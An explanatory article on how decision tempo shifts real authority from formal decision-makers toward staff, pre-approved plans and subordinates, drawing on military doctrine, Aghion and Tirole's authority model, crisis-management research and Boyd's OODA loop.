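# Decision tempo and the shift of authority toward pre-approved plans and planners

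## Who plans, who decides, and what a deadline changes

Decision tempo is the speed and rhythm at which an organisation decides and acts, relative to an opponent or to events. Armies, governments and trading firms try to raise it because a good decision that comes too late is often useless. But people who decide faster have less time to think, so they rely on earlier work, such as a plan staff have already drafted or an approval somebody gave last week. The person with the right to decide keeps that right but may have very little influence over what happens.

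The problem is easiest to see in armed forces, because they write down who may decide what. It also arises in nuclear command, the diplomacy of July 1914, financial markets and, more recently, wherever AI systems draft plans faster than anyone can read them.

### Commander, staff and subordinates

Under the U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), only an individual can hold the authority to command, and that person alone answers for what the unit does or fails to do. A staff of officers gathers information, works out options and writes the orders, but it lacks the commander's legal authority to enforce them. Subordinate commanders carry out the orders, usually by giving more detailed orders to the people below them. Each level in this chain (division, brigade, battalion, company) is called an echelon.

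Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to stop an enemy force from crossing a river, a kind of situation armies have often rehearsed. The brigade's sector has one road bridge. One friendly battalion is still on the far bank, and an engineer captain on the near bank has enough explosive to destroy the bridge.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, describes how a headquarters gets from such a mission to an order. The brigade commander and her staff first estimate how much time they have, and the executive officer draws up a timetable for the planning. They send out a warning order, an early notice that lets the captain start moving his explosives before anyone has settled what to do with them. The staff studies the mission and then drafts several courses of action, each of them one candidate way of carrying it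 out. Here there might be three:

- Destroy the bridge at once. The enemy cannot capture it, but the battalion has no road home.
- Move tanks to the far bank and hold the bridge intact for a later counterattack.
- Lay the charges, let the battalion cross, and destroy the bridge when the enemy gets close.

The staff tests each option against the enemy's likely moves, compares the results and recommends one. The commander picks one, changes it or tells the staff to think again. The staff then writes up her decision as an order, which determines whether the captain lays his charges.

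The commander formally made the decision, but the staff chose which three possibilities she would see and supplied most of what she knows about them. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their civilian examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may control the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions send up. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will usually refrain if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because she would probably pick something worse. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, since it leaves the superior little time to investigate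 for herself.

### The same bridge with two days and with ten minutes

A short deadline can take real authority away from the brigade commander in three ways. Her staff may have time to prepare only one option, so whoever wrote it has in effect made the choice. An approval she gave earlier may take effect without a new decision. Or the decision may pass to whoever is at the bridge.

With two days available, none of this has to happen. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) allows a properly manned planning cell in a division headquarters about two days for the whole process, and a brigade's problem is smaller. The staff can work up all three courses of action. The commander can drive to the river, ask why nobody has proposed a second crossing by pontoon, and get an answer. If an older defence plan contains an instruction about this bridge, she can read it and ask the division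 to change it. The captain can call if anything puzzles him.

Time does not guarantee any of this, though. Harrell reports that division staffs in large exercises typically sketch a plan and pass it straight to the people who assign targets, without first testing it against the enemy's likely responses. A commander who approves such a plan knows little about it, even after two days.

By the second night, the commander has chosen the third course of action and the charges are in place. Enemy tanks have come down a track the staff had judged impassable and are ten minutes from the bridge.

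Perhaps the operations officer radios her and recommends blowing the bridge. The only serious alternative is to defend the far bank, which would take a tank company that is an hour away. If she refuses, the enemy will drive across, so she agrees. Formally, she has made the decision, but whoever sent the explosives to the bridge and the tanks somewhere else had already ruled out the alternative. If she did that herself and understood what would follow, she has given up little authority, but if the staff did it while she was busy with another sector, they made the decision for her.

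Company directors can have the same problem. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who take no part until the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it, and that outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it. The remedy is to start early. The Center for Army Lessons Learned has the commander analyze the mission at the same time as the staff, so that she can compare their work with her own. If she does this on the first day, she will at least know what she is giving up if she has to approve the staff's plan on the second night.

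In another version of the night, nobody calls the commander, because her order from the day before already said to "destroy the bridge when enemy armour reaches the ridge". The tanks reach the ridge and the captain fires the charges. The commander made this decision yesterday, when she expected the battalion to be back across the river by now, but it is still on the far bank. If she signed the order without reading it closely, the staff officer who wrote that sentence really made the decision.

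Armies deliberately rely on earlier choices of this sort. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, advises units to write rehearsed "plays" into their standing procedures for use when leaders have only an hour or two to plan. In one example, a company commander has three hours before moving off. Under the rule that a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time, the commander has one hour to finish the plan. If the commander can simply announce an advance to find the enemy, with two platoons forward and one behind, the platoon leaders have their initial plan and know which rehearsals to run. The commander chooses which play to use, but the unit has already settled the play's details in training, perhaps under a different commander.

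Or the previous day's order might not cover tanks on that track, and the enemy might be jamming the radio. The captain then has to decide alone whether to destroy the bridge with several hundred of his own side still beyond it. In its doctrine, the U.S. Army assumes that subordinates often understand a battle better than headquarters does, and it expects them to act without waiting when their orders no longer make sense. It therefore does not regard the captain's situation as a breakdown of command.

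Whatever happens that night, the brigade commander remains responsible for the result, because the same doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility. She may therefore have to answer for a decision she made in name only or never knew about.

### Pre-planned, pre-approved and predelegated

People often say there is "a plan in place" without saying what remains to be decided, and they could mean any of three arrangements. A pre-planned option is a course of action that planners have worked out before the event, but someone must still decide to use it. A pre-approved plan is one that somebody has already authorised for use if stated conditions arise. Predelegation gives a subordinate advance authority to decide in stated circumstances. A captain with demolition charges on a bridge could be working under any of the three, depending on how his order is worded.

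| Arrangement | What the captain's order tells him | What remains to be decided on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-planned option | Prepare the bridge for demolition and wait for my word | The commander decides whether to destroy it |
| Pre-approved plan | Destroy the bridge when enemy armour reaches the ridge | Nobody decides whether to destroy it; the captain only judges whether the tanks have reached the ridge |
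| Predelegation | If the enemy threatens the bridge and you cannot reach me, use your judgement | The captain decides whether to destroy it |

Who decides depends on details that are easy to miss. If the pre-approved order had said "when the enemy threatens the bridge", the captain would have had to judge what counts as a threat, and the commander would have delegated the decision to him, perhaps unintentionally. And if a pre-planned option is the only one ready and there are ten minutes left, the commander's approval is close to a formality.

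Some military terms indicate whether a planned action still needs an order. The U.S. Army's manual of terms defines a "be-prepared mission" as one that a unit might have to execute, so someone must still order it. A "battle drill" is a rehearsed response to a common event on the battlefield, and soldiers who have practised their reaction to an ambush begin it without asking permission. A "branch" is a contingency option built into the main plan. The plan may name a condition that triggers the branch or leave the choice to the commander, so the term alone does not settle who decides.

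In September 1977, during a NATO exercise on the Iller River in Germany, Richard Kem, then a colonel of engineers, faced the question of which bridges the commander of a corps, the echelon above a division, should keep under personal control. The attack came while the division that was supposed to defend the river was still moving up. Kem recalls that the corps commander gave the engineers responsibility for the river line, knowing that they had no forces to defend it and were preparing the bridges for demolition. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Kem says the corps commander should keep as few bridges as possible, only those that are significant and critical at that level. The corps rewrote its defence plan to match and handed many more bridges down to the division commanders, telling them, "You've got to call me before you blow these; the others are yours."

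That sentence reserves some bridges as pre-planned options for the corps commander and predelegates the decision on the rest. Keeping the first group small makes sense because each reserved bridge requires a call up the chain when delay does the most harm. A corps commander who had to rule on forty bridges in an afternoon would also approve nearly everything the engineers proposed, and could lose control of the decisions that matter.

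### When the shift helps and when it harms

A shift in real authority is not always a loss. According to the U.S. Army, nobody in combat knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, thought that a commander who keeps intervening in person takes over other people's work and takes on more tasks than he can complete. The captain, who can see the tanks, may be better placed to decide than the commander looking at a map. A staff that has spent two days on a problem will also usually produce a better solution than its commander could invent in ten minutes, so deferring to the staff may be her wisest choice.

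Prepared plans go out of date. *Planning Effectively*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' planning doctrine, points out that the situation keeps changing while people plan, so the longer they take, the more it will have changed. Planners also tend to project the recent past forward in a straight line, so their assumptions about the more distant future are often badly wrong. Every plan needs assumptions, which the U.S. Army defines as things planners take to be true without positive proof because they cannot continue planning otherwise. The order to blow the bridge rested on two assumptions, that tanks could not use the track and that the battalion would be home by the second night. Neither appears in the sentence the captain is following. Harrell would give one staff cell the continuing job of checking such assumptions against incoming reports and correcting the plan as the fight gets closer.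 Without these checks, a pre-approved plan can still look sound long after the reasons for it have ceased to apply.

Under a pre-approved plan, there may also be nobody weighing the case at hand, a danger the other two arrangements largely avoid. The condition the captain was watching for has been met. The commander has heard nothing and believes the matter is closed. Both are doing their jobs properly, but neither job includes asking whether the bridge is worth stranding several hundred soldiers.

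Handing the decision to the captain would solve that problem, since he can presumably see that the battalion has not come back. But he may not know that the division needs this bridge for a counterattack the next morning. Armies try to address this with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, so that a subordinate who has lost contact can still work toward it. They also vary how much authority they delegate. The U.S. Army suggests tighter control where many units must coordinate closely, as in a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit, where waiting for instructions would waste the opportunity.

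The commander also cannot decide everything afresh. The U.S. Marine Corps considers it equally wrong for a company commander to spend an hour on a detailed plan when seconds matter and for a division commander to rush when days are available. At the bridge, adding "provided the battalion has crossed" to the order would have solved most of the problem. The condition would have been easy to add on the first day, but the commander would also have had to specify, while she still had time, who would decide if the battalion had not crossed.

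## Predicting where authority goes when time runs short

The brigade commander at the river had little real say on the second night because other people knew more than she did when she had to choose. In Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of this idea, the less a superior can find out before a decision, the more often her subordinates make it for her. Researchers who have studied ships, police forces and governments under pressure found less consistent patterns. Some saw decisions move down to whoever had the most skill, others saw them move up to the top, and in a few cases nobody decided at all.

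### The model

A superior and a subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first, and each person must do some work to find out which is their favourite. At least one project is so bad for each of them that neither would choose blindly.

The superior learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Either can improve the odds by working harder, at a cost. There are three possible outcomes:

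- The superior finds out, with probability E. She picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- Only the subordinate finds out, with probability (1 − E)e. He proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it does her some good.
- Neither finds out, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), and they do nothing.

The subordinate has real authority when he knows and the superior doesn't. Suppose the subordinate's chance of knowing, e, is 0.6. If the superior has plenty of time and her chance of knowing, E, is 0.8, the subordinate controls 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the decisions. If a shorter deadline cuts E to 0.4, the subordinate controls 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. His share triples, although he works no harder and the rules about who decides stay the same.

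The subordinate has good reason to work harder when E falls. His research benefits him only when the superior fails to find her own favourite project, since otherwise she ignores his proposal. If his favourite is worth b to him, a small increase in e brings him (1 − E)b per unit, and he keeps working until the burden of further effort would exceed that gain. When E falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that gain triples, from 0.2b to 0.6b.

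How far e rises depends on how steeply his costs climb. Suppose, for example, that the cost of a little more effort is proportional to e/(1 − e), which starts at zero and grows without limit as he nears certainty. That ratio must then triple too, from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises e from 0.6 to about 0.82. He now controls about 49% of decisions, more than she does.

| | Superior decides | Subordinate decides | Nothing happens |
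|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time: E = 0.8, e = 0.6 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Short deadline, same effort: E = 0.4, e = 0.6 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Short deadline, more effort: E = 0.4, e = 0.82 | 40% | 49% | 11% |

The superior may respond by checking even less. Let B be the value she gets from her own favourite option, and α the fraction of B she can expect from his favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α a congruence parameter, and it is high when the two want similar things. Her return on a little more research is (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as he becomes better informed and e rises. They assume that the two levels of effort settle at a stable point, so she doesn't stop checking altogether.

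How much the superior loses depends mostly on α. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, her expected benefit, before counting anyone's effort, falls from 0.91B to 0.84B if α is 0.9, and from 0.82B to 0.50B if α is 0.2. A superior with a loyal staff may come out ahead, since she also saves a lot of work.

The model also helps predict whether a subordinate will brief his superior early, if doing so would make her research easier. If he gets a fraction β of b when she chooses her own favourite, he gains from briefing her only if β is greater than e. With β at 0.7, he would brief her when e is 0.6 but not when it is 0.82. So a deadline that leaves more to the staff may also give them less reason to keep their commander informed.

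Some of the model's assumptions fail at the bridge. Doing nothing is harmless in the model, but here it lets the enemy cross the river. A short deadline may also leave the subordinate less time to learn anything, in which case e falls along with E and more decisions are made when neither person is informed. And an uninformed superior can sometimes do more than the model allows. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the serious candidates would harm her, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal is a different one. She needs evidence she can verify immediately. A commander with ten minutes left can't review the whole defence plan, but she can ask whether the battalion is back across the river.

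### Urgency and overload

To study urgency, Aghion and Tirole change the order of events so that the superior starts checking a proposal only when it reaches her. The project earns money from when she approves it until a better product replaces it, so each minute she spends checking loses a minute of earnings. She has to choose how long to check before approving the proposal anyway.

Suppose earnings count equally whenever they arrive, and let h be the chance per minute that checking settles the question. She should stop checking once the time remaining falls to α/((1 − α)h), which is ten minutes when h is 0.1 and α is 0.5. If the proposal arrives with thirty minutes left, she checks for up to twenty, and if it arrives with fifteen left, for up to five. With ten or fewer left, she approves it without checking it. If she trusts the subordinate more and α is 0.8, she does the same with any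 proposal that arrives with forty minutes or less left. Aghion and Tirole let h decline as she continues checking, which makes her stop sooner.

This result holds only when delay does harm. At the bridge, once the charges are in place, the commander loses little by waiting until the last moment her order can still take effect. With the same h, ten minutes of checking would give her a nearly two-in-three chance of learning what she needs. A staff officer who wants an answer in the first minute should be able to explain what would be lost by waiting the other nine.

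Subordinates can also create urgency. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without formally modeling this, that if a superior would dislike a proposal, the subordinate might hold it back until she has little time to examine it. She may learn to distrust late proposals, and then the tactic stops working.

Overload has much the same effect as a deadline. If one superior oversees many subordinates and finds each additional bit of attention harder to give, every new subordinate leaves less for the rest. E falls for all of them, and they work harder because she is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always overloads its managers a little. A manager with time to spare could promise not to intervene, but nobody would believe that she would stay away when something interesting came up. Subordinates do believe that an overloaded manager will intervene less, because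 she really is too busy.

She could also give all her attention to a few subordinates and none to the others. Aghion and Tirole set this possibility aside, but the NATO corps commander did something similar in 1977 by keeping authority over a few critical bridges and delegating it for the rest.

### Promises not to interfere

A superior may leave a subordinate's decision alone because she is too overloaded to interfere or because she chooses not to. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, examines the second case. It assumes that a boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation inside an organisation is only a promise, which the boss keeps for as long as it benefits her.

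Suppose a subordinate finds better projects when he trusts his boss, and his trust is worth 20 to her over the coming years. If he proposes a project that will leave her 15 worse off, she should approve it to keep his trust. If it will leave her 30 worse off, she should overrule him, even though he will stop trusting her. Informal delegation therefore tends to break down when the stakes are unusually high, or when the boss expects to leave soon and cares less about the future.

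A boss is more tempted to block a proposal when she can tell that it is bad for her. A deadline may therefore help a subordinate keep his informal authority by leaving the boss too little time to assess his proposals. But the emergency behind the deadline may also raise the stakes so much that she takes the decision back, and the theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who rubber-stamps a proposal because she doesn't know better from one who does know better but lets a small matter pass to gain a reputation for intervening only when it counts. Only the first has lost control, but both would leave the same record of approvals.

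### Aircraft carriers and control centres

Some organisations change who decides several times a day. From the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley spent years observing and interviewing people at three of them: the U.S. air traffic control system, the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in peacetime. All three did dangerous work at speed and had very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the results in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008).

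They found three patterns of authority in the same organisations. In routine periods, people followed rank and standard procedures. When the tempo rose, as when a carrier launched and recovered aircraft in quick succession, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill. Officers deferred to experienced petty officers well below them in rank, and people settled problems by talking directly to each other. In an emergency, such as a fire on the flight deck, the crew switched to duties they had rehearsed many times.

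*Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, likewise describes "different authority structures for normal, high tempo, and emergency times".

The high-tempo pattern is close to what Aghion and Tirole would expect. A chief petty officer with fifteen years on flight decks is much more likely than a young lieutenant to know the right course of action (e is much higher than E). Both want to keep aircraft from going over the side, so their interests are closely aligned (α is close to 1), and the lieutenant gives up little by deferring to the chief.

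In an emergency, by contrast, the crew has no time to find out who knows best, so they follow a drill that somebody chose earlier. Much of the real authority then lies with whoever wrote and approved the drill, who may be ashore. The crew still has to recognise the emergency, and a fire that starts in an unexpected place may require judgement that no drill supplies.

But the researchers chose these organisations because they performed well, so the study can't show how often similar arrangements fail elsewhere. Their crews also work under the same sort of time pressure every day and practise for it, unlike a ministry in its first hostage crisis.

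### Does a threat move control upward?

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, predicted a shift in the opposite direction. They reviewed earlier research and argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in a similar way. People take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people, higher up. Both changes push the organisation toward what it already does best, which is fine if the danger is familiar but risky if it isn't. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that later writers have tended to treat this rigidity as a defect, although Staw and colleagues thought it could be useful.

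In this theory, a threat is anything that makes people expect harm to their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999, *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity*). This includes a year of redundancies as well as a ten-minute deadline at a bridge, so evidence about threats applies only partly to deadlines.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the upward shift in pairs, using 78 male students at a U.S. Navy technical school. Each student met a supposed partner on a screen, actually an actor on videotape, who was introduced as either the higher-ranking Lieutenant Webster or the lower-ranking Seaman Webster. The student then looked at 25 pairs of checkerboard patterns, chosen to have no clear answer, and judged which pattern in each pair contained more white. For each pair, he made a choice, saw his partner's supposed choice, which was usually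 the opposite, and made a final choice. In half the conditions, the experimenters added stress. Students in these conditions expected a little tear gas to enter the room and were told that their own score alone would count for the team.

Under stress, both junior and senior students gave way more often when they disagreed with their partner. The junior students kept their own answer 57% of the time without stress and 41% with it, while the senior students kept theirs 73% and 60% of the time. Rank still mattered, but stress made the senior students more willing to listen. If stress centralised authority, only the junior students should have given way more often, and the senior students should have done so less often.

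The pairs were strangers doing a meaningless task, and their stress came from tear gas and responsibility rather than lack of time, so the experiment is limited evidence about how a headquarters behaves. It shows that subordinates can defer to leaders who are still willing to listen. Deference alone can be dangerous, though. Driskell and Salas describe an earlier flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control.

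Whether the leader or the expert has more influence may depend on how competent the expert is. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment with 40 teams, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Team members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account better than a general rule that crises favour leaders, although people's impressions of influence are only a rough measure of who decided.

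Where authority goes when time runs short is still an open question. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of the threat-rigidity literature, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) ask future researchers to clarify which kinds of threat make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two theories comes from confusing formal authority with real authority. Suppose a threat sends twice as many decisions to the top while the people there receive less information about each. They have more formal authority but a lower E, so they will approve more decisions and have less control over what those decisions contain. Either theory can then seem right, depending on which kind of authority an observer looks at.

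### Seven alternatives to centralisation

Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin looked at larger crises in *Crisis Decision Making* (1993), which Boin also reprinted. They compared published case studies of disasters, riots, hostage-takings and international confrontations. "Centralisation", they noted, could mean that a small group takes over, that national government takes over from local government, or that people accept a strong leader with emergency powers. They found plenty of examples of all three, but also seven other patterns:

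- Authority moves down informally.
- Authority moves down under a formal arrangement.
- Agencies bargain and compete.
- Officials leave a decision unmade, or deliberately do not act.
- People freeze.
- Those on the spot act without permission.
- Leaders insist that the problem belongs to someone else.

Time pressure explains some of the informal shifts of authority. In the early 1980s the Netherlands had 148 local police forces, mostly small or medium-sized, and a local commander facing a riot often needed reinforcements. Formally, the request had to go through the mayor to the provincial governor, who had to consult the Home Office. Commanders telephoned each other instead and obtained permission afterwards. Overload also shifted authority in December 1975. Ministers were already handling the hijacking of a train at Wijster when a second group seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam,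 so the city's mayor took on a prominent role that was not part of the national plans.

In 1985, British football supporters attacked the Italian section at the Heizel Stadium in Brussels, and 39 people died in the panic that followed. The fighting built up over about 25 minutes. Several gendarmes on the spot saw how serious it was becoming but did not act. They had vague instructions and couldn't reach their commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone higher.

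From cases like these, 't Hart and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on how much time people think they have, whether they work at the top or on the spot, and how the organisation ran before the crisis. For high time pressure, they suggested the following:

| Organisation before the crisis | People at the top | People on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid hierarchy | Try to centralise further | Freeze |
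| Flexible, project-style | Let decisions move down informally, or avoid responsibility | Act on their own |

With more time, they expected agencies to bargain and compete more.

These are hypotheses for later testing, and the cases were chosen to illustrate the variety, not to measure how common each pattern is. Some of the cases don't fit the hypotheses well. The paper describes riot police as strictly hierarchical, yet reports that in severe riots command tends to break down and lower ranks improvise, some by using excessive force and others by withdrawing without orders, so a rigid organisation can apparently either freeze or lose control of its lower ranks.

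When time runs short, the people with the highest rank may not make the important choices. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the masters of nearby ships began the rescue, and the master of the largest vessel coordinated it at sea. Politicians and senior officials hastily centralised the government's response in a policy centre ashore, but the masters had already made the decisions that shaped it. Those at the centre could do little except follow the reports, deal with the press and manage the large numbers of volunteers arriving.

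*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, by Aghion, Bloom and three colleagues, bears on the separate question of whether it is wise to let decisions move down. It compares firms before and after the 2008 financial crisis. A crisis makes a plant manager's local knowledge (e in Aghion and Tirole's terms) more valuable, but it also makes his interests diverge from headquarters' (α falls), since he may resist closing his own plant. The NBER's summary, *Decentralization Helps Firms Cope with Downturns*, reports that firms that had delegated more to plant managers did better during the crisis and just after it. That suggests local knowledge mattered more than the diverging interests, at least in a recession, when managers have months to use what they know.

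### Signs of lost authority

An outsider can often find out who really decides by counting a few things, most obviously the share of proposals that the superior alters or refuses. In a simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior refuses a share E(1 − α) of the subordinate's proposals, where E is the chance that the superior is informed about the projects and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one. An observer who sees only a 20% refusal rate can't tell whether the superior is poorly informed and often disagrees with her staff (E = 0.4, α = 0.5) or is well informed and seldom disagrees (E = 0.8, α = 0.75).

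A count of overrulings can also mislead because subordinates learn what not to propose. Aghion and Tirole warn that any such count has to allow for this self-censorship. If a staff knows that its commander rejects night attacks, it will stop proposing them, and she may approve every plan she receives while still being firmly in control.

Comparing the same commander and staff at different speeds can help show whether she is still checking their plans. Suppose she changes one plan in five when she has a day and one in fifty when she has ten minutes. Her staff's aims are probably much the same both times, so the most likely explanation is that she isn't really checking the rushed plans. She can test this by reviewing a random sample of rushed approvals later, when she has time, using only what someone could have told her at the time of the decision. If she would have changed many of them, she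 was rubber-stamping.

Another indicator is the number of serious options the commander saw. A plan presented beside two that nobody would choose counts as one option. Experienced commanders often recognise a situation and settle on the first workable response themselves, so a single option does not prove that she lost control. It matters more whether she could have obtained another option before the deadline, and whether she ever asks for one.

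It also helps to know who wrote the options, including any dropped before the decision-maker saw them. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* finds that American presidents are most powerful when setting the agenda and choosing among options, while bargaining between government departments best explains how the options took shape. A president may choose freely from a list and still have had little influence over what was on it. The same check applies when an AI system drafts the list.

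Outsiders often know who really makes an organisation's decisions. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who gets courted in the organisation and who benefits from its decisions. If suppliers take the operations officer to lunch and never call the commander, the operations officer probably chooses the equipment.

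## Deciding how fast the decision has to be: the OODA loop and its critics

A commander who wants to check her staff's work first needs to know how long she can spend on it, which depends on when her decision has to take effect. In war, an opponent has some influence over that deadline. The best-known account of what happens when one side decides faster than the other comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel who described conflict as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). In his briefings, much of the fastest action involves no explicit decision, and his claim is more complicated than the common reading that the faster side wins.

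### Working back from the deadline

The latest useful decision time is the last moment at which a decision can still take effect in time to matter. To find it, start from when the effect has to happen and subtract everything that must come between the decision and the effect:

Latest useful decision time = time of effect − execution − preparation − transmission

Suppose a battalion has to be in place to hold a bridge by 18:00. The move takes four hours, loading the vehicles takes an hour and a half, and writing and sending the orders takes half an hour. That makes six hours, so the commander has to decide by 12:00. If it is now 09:00, she has three hours to deliberate.

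Each hour saved after the decision leaves another hour to make it. If military police clear a faster road and cut the move to three hours, she can decide as late as 13:00 and deliberate for four hours instead of three. Cutting an hour of deliberation would only get the battalion to the bridge earlier, at 17:00, which may bring no benefit. A headquarters short of time should therefore look for time savings in its transport, radio communications and paperwork before it cuts deliberation.

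Each option has its own deadline. With invented figures for two alternatives, the commander's list might look like this:

| Option | Orders and preparation | Execution | Decide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battalion moves up and holds the bridge | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12:00 |
| A nearby company blocks the road beyond it | 1 hour | 2 hours | 15:00 |
| Engineers destroy the bridge | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 17:00 |

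A commander who has not decided by 12:30 has ruled out the first option, perhaps without noticing. By 15:30 only demolition is left, and her approval is close to a formality. The staff can at least warn her by listing each option with its deadline.

All these durations are estimates. If one such move in five takes five hours, a noon decision will come too late one time in five, and she would have to decide by 11:00 to cover those cases. The 18:00 arrival time is also an estimate, and the enemy partly controls it. If the enemy column speeds up and will arrive at 16:00, her deadline moves to 10:00. If her engineers block a road and delay it until 20:00, she has until 14:00. Slowing the enemy may give her more time to think than hurrying her staff would.

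### Getting inside the opponent's loop

Boyd, who died in 1997, wrote very little. He presented his ideas in long briefings and kept changing them. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), has seen 19 versions of it. Hammond also quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who thought Boyd deserved mention as "an outstanding general theorist of strategy" because of the loop.

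Boyd traced the loop to flight tests in the early 1970s, although many accounts trace it to dogfights in the Korean War. Brown and Osinga (2025) reproduce his handwritten note about its origin in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, a collection of his lectures with commentary. In the tests, two prototype fighters flew against each other. Diagrams of how each gained and lost energy had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily because it could switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly. Boyd concluded that a pilot who keeps changing the situation makes his opponent's responses out of date. He soon extended the idea to war in general: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

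Suppose one headquarters needs two hours to observe, orient, decide and act, and its opponent needs five. Both begin observing at 08:00. The slower side's order takes effect at 13:00, but the faster side has already acted at 10:00 and 12:00, so the order responds to a situation that has since changed twice. When the order fails, the slower staff begin to doubt their reports and ask for confirmation. This stretches their next cycle to six hours, and the faster side can now act three times in that cycle without working any faster than before.

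Boyd wanted to create that growing doubt. He wrote in *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), an edition of a briefing he last printed in 1987, that the aim of operating inside an adversary's loop is to trap the adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, reads the list as a deliberate sequence, in which each condition is harder to recover from than the last and tends to lead to the next, though he acknowledges that Boyd's slides don't describe it that way. The theory doesn't need the opponent to reach panic, because, as Price points out, even mild doubt slows and worsens his thinking.

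Speed can have the same effect on the side that uses it. Boyd warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually chaos, but also that a well-coordinated force without variety and rapidity becomes rigid and predictable. Pre-approved plans carry this second risk. An enemy who works out that the captain will blow the bridge when tanks reach the ridge can send two tanks there to make him blow it while his own battalion is still on the far side.

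Boyd considered orientation, the picture of the world that a person brings to events, the most important part of the loop. It comes from genetic heritage, culture, earlier experience and current events. In a lecture that Brown and Osinga transcribe, he said that two people reading the same book will highlight different passages. Likewise, two commanders reading the same report will notice different threats and think of different responses. Orientation therefore affects what people observe and which options occur to them before they decide.

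### Acting without a decision

Boyd did not draw a finished diagram of the loop until June 1995. In that sketch, according to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, "implicit guidance and control" runs from orientation straight to observation and to action, so people with the right habits can respond to what they see without stopping to decide. Brown says these links short-circuit the loop's other steps, and compares them to the understanding between members of a family or a sports team.

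Suppose the captain at the bridge has trained with his commander for two years. When he sees tanks on the ridge and his own battalion still across the river, he immediately sends a runner to hurry the battalion while his soldiers fire on the tanks. He doesn't compare options or ask permission. An investigator may later be unable to identify who decided to keep the bridge standing, because there may have been no moment when anyone made that decision.

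The commander still had some influence over what the captain did, but it came earlier, through the exercises she ran and the mistakes she corrected. His instructors and the people who wrote the doctrine they taught also influenced him. Formal authority covers decisions, but here the real authority lay with whoever had formed the captain's habits. A commander who delegates in this way has to put her effort into training, because she will have little to approve on the night.

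Boyd wanted armies to rely on such links as much as possible. His method was to put people with different skills through a wide range of situations together, until they formed similar pictures of events and trusted one another. They could then act quickly on their own and still serve the commander's purpose, in a system "whose secret lies in what's unstated". He developed this in opposition to the Pentagon's practice of responding to failures, such as the 1980 hostage rescue attempt in Iran, by buying more sensors, computers and communications.

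Anything left unstated is also hard to inspect. A commander can read an order about the ridge and add "provided the battalion has crossed", but she can only watch the captain's habits in exercises, or discover them when something goes wrong. The training itself poses another difficulty. Osinga notes that Boyd wanted commanders and headquarters to draw on people with varied backgrounds, so that they would have more than one way of seeing a problem, but the scheme also needs a common outlook, or units may respond in ways nobody expects. Too much agreement would give the whole force the same blind spots.

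To solve the problem of supervision, Boyd proposed that senior commanders give clear direction and monitor events without interfering. He came to dislike the phrase "command and control" and suggested "appreciation and leadership" instead. His main example comes from the historian Martin van Creveld's account of the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish spent most of his time visiting units, had staff officers follow two of his divisions in half-tracks, and listened in on his subordinates' radio networks. Once he heard that a subordinate's headquarters was forming an "entirely false" impression of the battle, and he was able to correct it.

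Gavish had a good chance of knowing better than his subordinates but still left most decisions to them. Aghion and Tirole doubted that a superior could make such restraint credible, since subordinates expect a boss who sees everything to meddle. Boyd relied on trust built beforehand to solve this problem. That may work in a division that has trained together for years, but it would be hard for a headquarters assembled a month ago.

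### Speed, timing and scale

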